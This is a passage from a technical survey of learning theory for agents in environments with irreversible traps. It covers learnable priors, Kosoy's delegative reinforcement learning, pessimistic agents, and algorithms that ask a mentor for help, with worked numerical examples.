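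The loss disappears in the long run if the environment is chosen at the start and never changes. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, study a set of MDPs that differ in their transition probabilities. They prove that any learner with uniformly sublinear regret over the set achieves the highest possible worst-case average reward. This is because no policy can guarantee more than the best average in the least favourable MDP, and such a learner achieves the best average in every MDP. For example, if the best averages in two MDPs are 0.5 and 0.9, the learner earns 0.5 in the first and 0.9 in the second.

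But exploration makes the learner fall behind the guaranteed average by an amount that grows with T, typically of order √T. Wang and Si therefore propose a policy that begins with the best policy for the worst-case MDP, runs a statistical test throughout, and starts to explore only if the data contradict that MDP. Its expected shortfall over any period is at most of the order of the span. Ignoring constants, a span of 10 means a shortfall of about 10 over a million steps, instead of about 1,000.

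This requires MDPs that a learner can learn. Wang and Si assume that the MDPs are weakly communicating, and they construct a set of MDPs without this property in which every policy has linear regret. The two-environment problem is a simple case of such a set.

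## Bayesian learners in environments with traps

No learner can guarantee low regret in both environments of the two-environment problem, but a learner may have reason to think one of them more likely. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment, and updates these probabilities as it observes more. The prior matters more than usual when the environment may contain traps, because the learner may enter a trap before its observations correct the prior.

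### Learnable priors

Much of the theory on this problem comes from Kosoy. She scales discounted reward so that the total lies between 0 and 1:

U = (1−γ) × Σ γⁿ r_n,

where the sum runs over all steps n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The Bayesian regret of a policy π under a prior ζ is

The Bayesian regret BR(π, γ) is the average, over environments μ drawn from ζ, of the highest expected U that any policy achieves in μ minus the expected U of π in μ.

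The comparator in each environment is the best policy for that environment, followed from the start. Dividing the Bayesian regret by 1−γ converts it into units of reward. With γ = 0.999, the planning horizon is 1,000 steps, so a Bayesian regret of 0.05 is a loss of 50 units.

A prior is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose Bayesian regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward under the prior. It also has the lowest Bayesian regret, because the comparator's reward doesn't depend on the learner. A prior is therefore learnable exactly when the Bayesian regret of the Bayes-optimal policies goes to zero.

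Suppose the learner in the two-environment problem assigns a probability of 0.9 to the environment where action a leads to heaven. The Bayes-optimal policy takes action a, and its Bayesian regret is 0.1 for every γ. A longer horizon doesn't reduce this regret, so the prior is unlearnable. Any prior that gives positive probability to every computable environment is also unlearnable, since those environments include this pair.

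Some priors with traps are still learnable. Suppose a sign next to the two actions shows which one leads to heaven, and reading it takes one step without reward. A learner that reads the sign first has a regret of 1−γ, which goes to zero as γ goes to 1. This prior is learnable because the learner can find out which action leads to hell without taking it, even though hell is still permanent.

Whether a prior is learnable also depends on how one divides it into environments. In Kosoy's example, a fair coin inside the environment decides which button leads to heaven. Even the best policy for this single environment reaches heaven only half the time, so every policy that presses a button has zero regret. With two equally likely environments instead, the agent has the same chance of reaching heaven, but its regret is 1/2. Bayesian regret therefore depends on which uncertainty is treated as the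 learner's ignorance and which as chance in the world, while the Bayes-optimal policy is the same under both descriptions.

### Why Bayes-optimality is hard to compute

Kosoy argues against replacing regret with a requirement that the learner follow the Bayes-optimal policy for its prior. Such a policy always exists, but she says that finding it is NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses, so a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. She adds that even checking whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard.

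She states both claims briefly, but a short construction proves them. It starts from a logical formula made of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause is a standard NP-hard problem. The construction has one hypothesis for each clause, all equally likely. In each hypothesis, the agent passes the variables in a fixed order and chooses "true" or "false" for each. The first choice that satisfies the hypothesis's clause sends the agent to heaven. If the agent passes the last variable without satisfying the clause, it goes to hell.

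Until the agent reaches heaven, its observations are the same under every hypothesis that remains possible, so its choices amount to one assignment fixed in advance. Its chance of reaching heaven is the share of clauses that this assignment satisfies. The comparator knows the clause and always reaches heaven, so the regret approaches the share of unsatisfied clauses as γ approaches 1. For γ close enough to 1, the Bayes-optimal policy satisfies as many clauses as possible, and the prior is learnable exactly when some assignment satisfies them all. With three variables and all eight clauses that contain each variable or its negation, every assignment violates exactly one clause, so the lowest possible regret approaches 1/8.

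The problem is hard even though each hypothesis is a simple environment, a deterministic MDP with one state per variable plus heaven and hell. It remains hard if we settle for an approximation, because guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the three-variable clauses above 7/8 is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies all of them. Kosoy proposes studying how good an approximation is possible, and leaves open whether finding the Bayes-optimal policy is harder than the problems in NP.

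In environments without traps, Thompson sampling approaches Bayes-optimality as γ approaches 1, provided there are few hypotheses and each has an optimal policy that is easy to compute.

### Should a learner have to have low regret?

In 2018, Kosoy proposed a research agenda to find a mathematical definition of intelligence in the form of a regret bound. One critic replied that a regret bound is the wrong requirement where traps exist. The critic argued that no reasonable assumption should exclude either of the two environments, so one should give up asymptotic optimality and use something like AIXI, which maximizes expected reward under a fixed prior.

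The critic mainly argued that people avoid traps by thinking, not just by trial and error. Nobody started nuclear wars to test the theory of nuclear deterrence. The response to CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, relied on scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover alone. The critic didn't expect the real world to be a favourable environment, so an algorithm that can only handle favourable environments would not be safe to run there.

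Kosoy answered that a learning algorithm in her sense need not try everything. Thompson sampling, for example, doesn't test an action that the agent's beliefs already rule out. She wants to describe an environment in which an agent can learn enough about each trap before reaching it. She suggested that humanity may live in such an environment, because a small group can rarely do irreversible harm to everyone, but she noted that this is not reassuring about future risks.

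She also did not want to settle for Bayes-optimality, because a Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over its prior but may do badly in the actual world. She calls one way this can happen "Bayesian paranoia". Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step, and raising its left arm would increase this to 0.55 forever. If it assigns 10% probability to the hypothesis that raising the arm leads to hell, the expected value of raising it is 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, which is less than 0.5. The agent therefore keeps its arm down, never learns that the hypothesis is false, and misses out on 0.05 per step for as long as it runs.

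The critic thought evolution could explain why people don't have such priors, since many priors arise and those that work survive. But the critic agreed that the existence of a simple prior that works well in our universe needs an explanation, which Bayesian theory doesn't supply.

Kosoy conceded that one could use Bayes-optimality to define intelligence and keep regret bounds for guaranteeing that a machine learns what people know. She later described Bayes-optimality as the only obvious natural requirement when a prior is unlearnable, and looked for approximations to it that a computer can find. This is close to the critic's position on the benchmark. The disagreement about favourable environments is harder to settle because it depends on what the world is like as well as on the mathematics.

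### Expanding the set of safe actions

Kosoy's expanding safety envelope is one attempt to find priors that are both learnable and easy to recognize. Each hypothesis comes with a list of safe actions for every state. An action is safe if taking it doesn't lower the best achievable value in the limit as γ approaches 1. The list must include at least one action in each state that is Blackwell-optimal, meaning optimal for every γ close enough to 1. The procedure is then:

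1. Find the actions that are on the safe list under every hypothesis that remains possible.
2. Choose at random among these actions. If some state has none, the procedure fails.
3. For each hypothesis, work out in which set of states the agent can end up, and assume that it learns how its safe actions work there.
4. Eliminate the hypotheses that conflict with what it has learned. This may add actions to the known safe ones, so return to step 1.

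The process ends when the agent has enough safe actions to follow an optimal policy, or when further exploration reveals no new safe actions. In the example with the sign, waiting and reading are safe from the start. Reading the sign rules out one hypothesis, so the agent learns that the good action under the other hypothesis is safe. Without the sign, the agent can only wait forever.

Kosoy argues that a designer can check in advance how this process would end, in time polynomial in the numbers of states and hypotheses. This doesn't contradict the hardness of checking learnability, because some learnable priors fail the test. In the construction with clauses, for example, a choice safe under one hypothesis may lead to hell under another.

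The proposal still has no regret theorem. Kosoy asked what bounds hold for priors that pass the test, and whether one can find the most probable set of hypotheses that passes when the whole prior doesn't. In 2023, she still listed the proposal as a research direction, with a weaker comparator, the best policy that uses only safe actions the agent can discover. She also pointed out that with a rich prior, an agent could at best establish approximately that a new action is safe. Safe exploration methods in robotics similarly expand a set of policies known to be safe, but they rely on regularity assumptions about the safety constraints.

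### Delegative reinforcement learning

An agent that can't safely find out which actions are traps may learn this from a mentor. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proves a regret bound for an agent that acts in a single unbroken run in an environment with traps. The agent sometimes delegates to a mentor (called an "advisor" in the paper), who then chooses the action, and the agent sees both the choice and the next state.

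The agent knows the states, actions and rewards. It has N hypotheses, each of which specifies both how actions change the state and how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state. One of the hypotheses must be true. The mentor must also be "ε-sane", which has two parts:

- The mentor never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run value.
- In every state, the mentor takes some Blackwell-optimal action with a probability greater than ε.

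A sane mentor can be very inefficient. In a bandit, where no action is a trap, a mentor who pulls levers uniformly at random is sane for any ε below one divided by the number of levers. An agent that always delegates to such a mentor can therefore have linear regret.

The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling with a safety check. It begins with equal belief in all N hypotheses and divides the run into intervals of T steps:

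1. At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs. It plans to follow an optimal policy for that hypothesis, choosing actions that the mentor would take with a probability above ε.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes it. If even one remaining hypothesis gives it a probability of zero, the agent delegates.
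3. After each step, it updates its beliefs using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's action.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check, and delegates if no action passes.

The check works because a sane mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap. As long as the agent hasn't discarded the true hypothesis, every action that passes the check is safe. Discarding improbable hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks. Otherwise, it would keep delegating because of hypotheses that are nearly ruled out.

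The number of delegations stays small because each one provides information. Suppose the agent wants to take an action that the mentor would take with probability above ε under the hypothesis the agent drew, but never under another hypothesis. The agent assigns both hypotheses probability at least η, so watching the mentor reduces its uncertainty by an amount of order ηε on average. The initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε), apart from cases where the agent discards the true hypothesis.

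### The regret theorem

Kosoy's main theorem applies when γ is close enough to 1 that the Blackwell-optimal policies are optimal under every hypothesis. For A actions and some constant C, the regret averaged over the N hypotheses is at most

C × [ηN + t̄/T + √((1−γ)T ln N/η) + ((1−γ)T ln N/η²) × (1/ε + A)].

The quantity t̄ measures how much value can be lost through a mistake that is not fatal, and is closely related to the span. Each hypothesis has a largest rate at which the best achievable value changes with the discount factor, over all states and all discount factors between γ and 1, and t̄ is the average of these rates over hypotheses.

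The first term covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. The second is the reward lost when an interval leaves the agent in a worse but not fatal position, so longer intervals reduce it. The third is the loss from following a wrong hypothesis until the evidence reveals the error, and the fourth comes from delegation. The last two grow with T because the agent keeps the same hypothesis throughout an interval.

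With suitable values of η and T, and γ close enough to 1, the regret under every single hypothesis is at most

C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t̄ + 1)]^(1/4) × (1−γ)^(1/4).

In units of reward, the regret bound grows as the 3/4 power of the planning horizon. For a horizon of a million steps, the bound is about 32,000 if we ignore the other factors, and the number of delegations is on the order of 32.

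The number of states doesn't appear in the bound, but the number of hypotheses, N, has an exponent of 3/2. This makes the bound useless for a learner that knows little about how its environment works. With ten states and five actions, there are 10⁵⁰ deterministic ways in which actions could change the state, so the factor N^(3/2) alone would be 10⁷⁵. Kosoy left bounds in terms of states and actions to later work. *Dimensional regret without resets* derives a bound for environments without traps that depends on measures of the hypothesis set's complexity, with the aim of extending it to delegation.

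### Two levers and a cautious mentor

Suppose an agent can pull a red lever, pull a blue lever, or wait. One lever gives a reward of 1 each time the agent pulls it, and the other sends the agent to hell. Waiting is safe but gives no reward. The agent has two equally likely hypotheses about which lever is good. Under both, the mentor waits 90% of the time and pulls the good lever 10%.

Suppose the agent first draws the hypothesis that the red lever is good and considers pulling it. Under the other hypothesis, the mentor would never pull the red lever, so the agent delegates. If the mentor waits, the agent learns nothing, because waiting is equally likely under both hypotheses. The first time the mentor pulls a lever, the probability of one hypothesis drops to zero. From then on, the agent pulls the good lever at every step without help.

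This takes ten delegations on average, nine of which bring no reward, so the expected regret is about 9 units over any long run. The mentor acting alone would have an expected regret of 900 units over 1,000 steps. The agent does far better because it needs the mentor only to identify the good lever.

The theorem's bound is much higher than the actual regret on this problem. For γ = 0.999, the recommended settings are about η = 0.26 and T = 4. With C = 1, the bound on scaled regret is about 1.04, which is above the maximum possible regret, while the actual figure is about 0.009. The bound falls to 0.1 only when the horizon is about 12 million steps. With 100 hypotheses and the other values unchanged, the horizon would have to be about 10¹⁸ steps.

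### How sane can a mentor be?

The assumption about the mentor excludes the hardest part of the original problem, because it requires somebody who already knows how to avoid every trap. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, acknowledged this limitation in an earlier version of the theory with the same rate. She called the assumption unrealistic for people in the real world and noted that it prevents the theory from describing an AI that averts catastrophes people can't. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, mentions a variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the mentor couldn't mitigate alone.

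The 2017 version also covers "corrupt" states, in which the mentor and the reward signal stop being reliable. It assumes that the mentor never leads the agent from an uncorrupted state into a corrupt one, and that a sufficiently good action that avoids corrupt states is always available. Under these assumptions, the agent achieves the same regret rate. A countably infinite class of hypotheses is still learnable, but the paper gives no rate for it.

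Michael Cohen objected in a comment that the result seems to apply only to ergodic MDPs, because one step of the proof assumes that every state is reachable from the start. This objection seems mistaken, because the proof doesn't require that the agent can return from every state it reaches. In the two-environment problem, hell is reachable from the start, but the agent can't return from it.

A more serious objection is that a mentor who is sane when acting alone may not be sane when taking over from the agent. For example, an agent halfway through building a nuclear reactor might delegate the next step to a mentor who doesn't understand reactors. Kosoy suggested that the mentor keep a diary of their reasoning and treat it as part of the environment. An agent that learns from the mentor would then have to keep the diary too, since the mentor wouldn't build a reactor without an explanation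 of how it works. She hoped to analyze this idea formally.

### A guarantee for each horizon

Kosoy's algorithm must be given the discount factor in advance, because η and T depend on it. Her theorem therefore gives a separate policy for each horizon and doesn't bound the regret of a single policy as time passes. Most of the bounds in earlier sections do, or can be converted to bounds that do.

In an earlier model, the mentor may take a fatal action with some small probability. A reader objected that if the agent has a fixed positive probability p of entering a trap, its regret over T steps is at least of order pT, which is linear in T. Kosoy replied that p is not fixed, because both the mentor and the agent become more careful as the horizon grows. p can therefore shrink fast enough for pT to be sublinear.

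The example with the sign shows why this matters. Suppose each reading of the sign is right with a probability of only 60%, independently of the others. The learner reads until one answer leads the other by d readings, and then acts on it. Its expected regret is:

| Lead d | Average number of readings | Chance of hell | Regret over 1,000 steps | Regret over 100,000 steps | Regret over 10 million steps |
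|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 1.7% | 65 | 1,750 | 170,000 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.03% | 100 | 130 | 3,100 |
| 30 | 150 | 0.0005% | 150 | 150 | 200 |

The policy in every row has linear regret in the long run, but a learner that chooses d to suit the horizon has only logarithmic regret. No single policy can achieve sublinear regret in both environments. If a policy ever acts after some sequence of readings, the same sequence could have occurred in the other environment, where that action leads to hell, and if it never acts, it earns nothing. A bandit learner can restart with a longer horizon whenever the old one runs out, but this learner can't choose again once it has acted.

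So Kosoy's reply is correct, but the designer has to decide in advance how long the guarantee must last. If a policy designed for 1,000 steps runs for 10 million, its 1.7% chance of entering hell leads to an expected loss of 170,000 units.

### A pessimistic agent that matches its mentor

Cohen and Hutter also use a mentor, but with a weaker comparator. Their agent, introduced in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), only aims to do at least as well as the mentor. It considers a much wider range of environments than Kosoy's agent, including ones where the next observation depends on the entire history.

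A pessimistic agent takes its models of the world in order of current probability, from the highest down, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. Suppose a new plan is worth 1 in a model with a probability of 0.90 and 0 in two others with probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, while a familiar plan is worth 0.6 in all three. A Bayes-optimal agent chooses the new plan, which has an expected value of 0.90. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 keeps the first two models and chooses the familiar plan. With β = 0.85, it would keep only the first model and choose the new plan.

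Such caution discourages exploration, so the agent sometimes lets the mentor act instead. Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy is eventually at least about as high as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. They also prove, under an assumption about the agent's class of models, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before, and the designers needn't list the events they are worried about.

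The value guarantee compares the two policies from the learner's state, so by itself it doesn't protect the learner from traps. The second theorem does, if falling into the trap would be unprecedented.

In the two-lever example, the mentor earns 0.1 per step, so matching the mentor guarantees only 0.1, although the pessimistic agent may do better. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning guarantees nearly 1 over a long enough horizon, but only if the mentor never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally. Kosoy has said that she makes these stronger assumptions because she wants near-optimal performance from an agent whose mentor doesn't achieve it.

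*Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents* describes an agent whose beliefs allow for a very large penalty, −L. Once it has come to expect high rewards, it avoids new schemes that might plausibly lead to the penalty, and it hands control to a safe mentor whenever its predicted value falls below a fixed threshold. It explores with the mentors' help less and less often, and its regret against the best mentor is sublinear. A safety theorem shows that the agent's own optimizing policy never brings about certain simply describable events unless a mentor has done so first.

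### When the learner can't see its reward

A prior can be unlearnable even without traps. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which an agent has two actions, one that always leads to a state worth 1 and one that always leads to a state worth 0. The agent can switch actions at every step, so no mistake is irreversible, but both states look the same and it never sees its reward.

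The agent can never learn which action is better. If the two possibilities are equally likely, every policy earns 1/2 per step on average, while the comparator earns 1 at every step after the first. The regret is therefore nearly half the available reward, as in the two-environment problem.

Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value given what the agent has observed makes the regret zero, but only by weakening the comparator. Every policy's expected reward stays the same, while the comparator's reward falls to 1/2 per step. The new comparator knows how its actions affect what it sees, but has to evaluate the results as if it didn't know which state is better.

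Kosoy excludes such cases by requiring the reward to depend only on features of the environment that the agent could detect by some experiment. She illustrates this with a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. The robot sees the colour of each ball but doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it must weigh some to tell whether it is sorting them correctly. She proves that if such a reward function is continuous and treats a mixture of situations as a lottery between them, the agent can run an experiment that ends with probability 1 and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward.

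For MDPs with visible states, she derives a Bayesian regret bound whose leading term is of order

[(τ + t_est) × (D₁ + 1) × (D₂ + 1) × (1−γ) × ln(1/(1−γ))]^(1/3).

Here τ is the largest span under any hypothesis, t_est is the longest expected duration of an experiment, and D₁ and D₂ measure the complexity of the set of possible reward functions. In units of reward, the bound grows as the 2/3 power of the horizon, up to logarithmic factors. This is worse than a square-root rate because the agent has to interrupt useful work to learn about its reward function. The bound also requires τ to be finite, which excludes traps.

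## Matching a mentor while asking less and less

Kosoy's delegative agent needs a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one. Plaut and colleagues study a learner without such a list. It acts in an MDP that may have infinitely many states and irreversible actions, and the environment never resets. The learner doesn't know how its actions change the state and never sees a reward. Its only feedback comes from a mentor, whom it can ask what to do in the current state.

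Regret is measured from the start against the mentor, who need not be optimal. The learner aims for both sublinear regret and a sublinear number of questions. Meeting both goals is difficult, although either is easy alone, since a learner that always asks has no regret and one that never asks meets the second goal.

The result builds on *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), which covers only safety and leaves open whether a learner can reach both goals in such MDPs. The paper answering that question first appeared in 2025 as *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*. The latest version is titled *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* and adds a fourth author, Hanlin Zhu. It also proves a more general form of the 2024 safety result, which covers a family of algorithms instead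 of one.

### Safety as a product of probabilities

In the 2024 setting, the learner faces a state s_t at each step and chooses an action a_t. The number μ_t(s_t, a_t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. The probability of surviving the whole run is the product of these numbers, and the regret is

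R(T) = Π μ_t(s_t, m(s_t)) − Π μ_t(s_t, a_t),

where m(s) is the mentor's action in state s and both products run from t = 1 to T. Both use the learner's states. The mentor's own trajectory comes in only later, when the learner also has to earn reward.

Sublinear regret is too weak a requirement for safety. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner runs a risk of 1/√T at every step. These risks add up to √T, which is sublinear, but over a million steps the learner survives with a probability of only about e^(−1000). Plaut and colleagues therefore require subconstant regret, meaning that the total regret, not just the average per step, goes to zero as T grows. Risk never goes away during a run, so a learner can achieve this only by knowing T in advance and taking more care in longer runs.

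### When an answer carries over to another state

With finitely many states and a mentor who always does the same thing in the same state, the learner can ask once in each state and have no regret at all. With infinitely many states, it may never see the same one twice, so an answer is useful only if it also applies elsewhere. The assumption that makes this possible is local generalization:

|μ_t(s, m(s)) − μ_t(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

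Each state is a point in n-dimensional space, and L is a constant. The left side is the change in survival probability when a learner in state s copies what the mentor would do in state s′. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.02, copying lowers that probability by at most 0.002.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with spots on an X-ray. Suppose the mentor orders a biopsy for every spot over 3 mm and leaves smaller ones alone. The assumption holds if the risk of cancer rises gradually from zero at 3 mm, because leaving a 3.1 mm spot alone is then only slightly worse than a biopsy. It fails if the risk jumps from 0 to 10% at 3 mm. A learner that treats a spot just over the limit like one just under it then adds a 10% risk, however close the two sizes are, so no value of L is large enough. The reply is that a better description of the states would place these two spots far apart.

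If the mentor always picks the safest action, local generalization follows from ordinary continuity. Suppose each action's survival probability changes by at most L per unit of distance. Where the safest action changes, the two actions must then be about equally safe, and local generalization holds with a constant of 2L.

### Ask constantly or fail

Local generalization alone doesn't solve the problem. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that asks a sublinear number of questions, the worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows. A regret of 1 means the mentor is certain to survive and the learner is certain not to.

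The proof draws states at random between 0 and 1 and divides this range into f equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action's survival probability falls from 1 at the edges of the section to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, as steeply as local generalization allows. Since both actions are safe at the edges, an answer in one section gives no information about the next.

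A learner that asks q questions gets information about at most q sections. In the other sections it has to guess, and it is wrong half the time on average. A wrong guess adds an average risk of L/(4f), so the average risk per step is about L/(8f), and the chance of surviving T steps is about e^(−LT/(8f)).

The number of sections, f, must be neither too large nor too small. If f = T and L = 1, a wrong guess does so little harm that a learner that is always wrong still survives with a probability of at least 61%. If there are fewer sections than questions, the learner can ask about all of them. The proof takes f = √(qT). With this choice and L = 1, a learner that asks √T questions survives 10,000 steps with a probability of about 30%, a million steps with about 2%, and 100 million steps with about 4 in a million.

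### How complicated the mentor may be

In this construction, the mentor follows an arbitrary pattern that becomes more complicated as T grows. We can avoid this problem by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. There are two standard ways to measure the simplicity of a class when there are two actions.

The VC dimension of a policy class is the largest number of states on which its policies can produce every possible combination of actions. Consider threshold policies, which take action 0 below some point between 0 and 1 and action 1 above it. In a single state, some threshold policies take action 0 and others take action 1, but for two states, no threshold policy takes action 1 in the lower one and action 0 in the higher one, so the VC dimension is 1. The policy class in the impossibility proof has VC dimension f.

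The Littlestone dimension of a policy class is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on any predictor. The opponent picks each state after seeing the earlier predictions, and its answers must all match a single policy in the class. For a class of 1,000 policies, the dimension is at most 9, because a predictor that follows the majority of the remaining policies eliminates at least half of them with each mistake. For thresholds it is infinite, because the opponent can keep presenting the midpoint of the range where the threshold may still lie and declare every prediction wrong.

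This attack requires the opponent to place each state with perfect precision, which smoothness rules out. States are σ-smooth if no set of states is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed baseline distribution. With σ = 0.1, a region with baseline probability 0.001 has probability at most 0.01 at any step, so the opponent can't keep placing states in the shrinking region around the threshold.

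The theorems require either a finite Littlestone dimension, with no restriction on the states, or a finite VC dimension and smooth states. In an MDP, smoothness restricts the transitions. If an action leads to a particular state with certainty, that state must have a baseline probability of at least σ, and at most 1/σ states can have a probability that high. A machine that moves exactly as commanded through a large space therefore violates the smoothness condition.

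### A simple case

Plaut and colleagues also give an algorithm for states on a line that works for threshold mentors even if an opponent chooses the states. It divides the line into intervals of length 1/g, asks the mentor once in each interval, and repeats the answer whenever a state falls there. Once it has used an interval T/g times, it splits the interval in half and asks again in each half.

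Suppose T is a million, g is 10,000, L is 1 and the states lie between 0 and 1. The learner can make mistakes only in the interval that contains the threshold, which is 0.0001 long, so each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.0001. After 100 uses, the total is at most 0.01. The learner then splits the interval. The half that contains the threshold adds at most 0.005, the next half at most 0.0025, and so on, so the total risk is at most 0.02. The learner asks at most 5g = 50,000 questions, or 5% of the steps.

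The learner can afford these mistakes because they happen close to the threshold, where local generalization makes both actions almost equally safe.

### Predict, but ask when the state is unfamiliar

The general algorithm combines a predictor of the mentor's actions with a test for unfamiliar states. Plaut and colleagues show that many predictors would do. In their main example, each step works as follows:

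1. The predictor keeps a weight for each policy in the class, or in a finite approximation of it. It proposes each action with a probability equal to the total weight of the policies that recommend it.
2. The learner looks through the unfamiliar states in which it has asked before. Among those where the mentor took the proposed action, it finds the one nearest to the current state.
3. If that state is more than ε away, or if there is none, the learner asks the mentor and follows the answer.
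4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
5. With probability k/T, it also asks a question just to train the predictor, and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the mentor.

The first of the three counts in the analysis is the number of wrong predictions. A good predictor trained on the mentor's action at every step would make at most d mistakes for a class of Littlestone dimension d, or about d × ln T + 1/σ for VC dimension d and smooth states. This learner trains its predictor on only a fraction k/T of the steps, so the bound on its mistakes is about T/k times as large.

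The learner takes a wrong action only if the mentor took the same action in a state at most ε away, so local generalization limits the added risk from each mistake to Lε. A product of probabilities falls by at most the sum of the reductions in its factors, so the total added risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes.

The third count is the number of questions about unfamiliar states. Two such states must be more than ε apart if the predictor was right in both and the mentor's action was the same in both, because otherwise the second would have been familiar. Only about (D/ε)^n states that far apart fit into a region of diameter D.

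In one dimension with T = 100 million and L = d = D = 1, the recommended settings are k = T^(3/4), or a million training questions, and ε = 1/√T = 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms:

- The learner makes about T/k = 100 mistakes.
- Each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.0001, for a total of at most 0.01.
- Questions about unfamiliar states number about 10,000 per action, so nearly all of the million or so questions are for training.

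### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A learner that avoids catastrophe might still earn little reward, like a robotic vehicle that never leaves the garage. Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner with subconstant regret in every problem of the kind above must also imitate the mentor closely enough to earn nearly the same reward. The proof doesn't require any change to the algorithm.

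Let s′_t be the states that the mentor would visit alone. By adding and subtracting the reward for the mentor's actions in the learner's states, we can split the regret into two parts:

R(T) = E[Σ r(s′_t, m(s′_t)) − Σ r(s_t, m(s_t))] + E[Σ r(s_t, m(s_t)) − Σ r(s_t, a_t)].

The first part is the loss from being in worse states than the mentor, and the second is the loss from taking worse actions in those states. If the mentor goes to heaven and the learner goes to hell at step 1, the learner loses 1 from the bad action and T − 1 from the bad states. Each part contains only immediate rewards, unlike in the performance difference lemma.

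The learner loses at most 1 each time its action differs from the mentor's, so 100 such mistakes add at most 100 to its loss.

The loss from bad states requires local generalization for the transitions: if the learner copies the mentor's action from a state at distance x, the probability of landing in any given set of states changes by at most Lx. The proof then has four steps:

1. Let Δ_t be the largest amount by which the mentor is more likely than the learner to be in any one set of states at step t. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the mentor's states are worth at most Δ_t more than the learner's at that step.
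2. Both start in the same state, so Δ_1 = 0. If both then took the mentor's actions, Δ_t could never grow. It grows only by the amount that the learner's own action changes the probabilities for the next state.
3. To bound the sum of these changes, pick any set of states X_t for each step and define μ_t(s, a) as the probability that action a leads from s into X_t. The sum of the changes is then the sum of the differences μ_t(s_t, m(s_t)) − μ_t(s_t, a_t), which is the total added risk in the safety problem.
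4. The learner never observes μ, so its safety guarantee holds for every possible μ at once, including the one for the least favourable sets. In the example, Δ_t is therefore at most about 0.01 at every step.

Over 100 million steps, the loss from bad states is at most 0.01T, or a million. Bad actions add only 100, so the learner's average reward is within about 0.01 of the mentor's.

In effect, the proof allows a 1% chance that the learner ends up somewhere the mentor would not have gone, and counts all later reward as lost if it does. This is accurate for a trap, but overstates the loss when the learner can get back.

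### Rates

Apart from constants, the final bounds for an MDP with two actions are

regret ≤ L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d × ln T + 1/σ),

questions ≤ T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ),

where Dⁿ is now an expected value, because the diameter D of the set of visited states depends on the run. The terms 1/σ drop out if the Littlestone dimension is finite. For more actions, the learner can run one predictor per action. If we set all the other factors to 1, regret and questions are each the following share of T:

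| Dimension n | Share after 100 million steps | Steps until the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 4.6% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 22% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 43% | 10⁴⁴ |

The guarantee is useful only if a few numbers describe everything relevant about a state. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n, the number of dimensions, is large. The cause is the number of questions needed to cover such a space, which they expect an initial data set of the mentor's decisions could greatly reduce. Ortner and Ryabko obtained a regret bound with the same exponent in 2012 for infinite MDPs in which every error is recoverable, so permanent errors need not make the exponent worse when the agent has a mentor.

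The rates also differ from those of the 2024 algorithm. In one dimension with T = 100 million, the 2024 bounds allow an added risk of about 0.002 with 4.6 million questions, while the newer bounds allow 0.01 with 1 million questions.

### Asking for trial runs

An earlier paper, *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019), lets the learner request a different kind of help: rollouts, which are trial runs from its current state. According to Plaut and colleagues, both the regret bound and the number of rollouts depend on a quantity γ* that measures roughly how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both grow linearly with T. The regret bound is also proportional to the number of states, so it gives no guarantee when there are infinitely many states.

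The newer bound contains no such quantity, and it holds even if a wrong action is always fatal. But local generalization partly serves the same purpose as γ*, since it limits the harm a wrong action can do in a familiar state. If an action is fatal in one state but safe for the mentor in another state at distance x, then L must be at least 1/x, and the regret bound is proportional to L.

### What the guarantee depends on

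The learner never sees a reward, so it has no basis for improving on the mentor. Kosoy's agent, by contrast, can do better than a mentor who is merely safe, and this stronger guarantee comes from its hypotheses.

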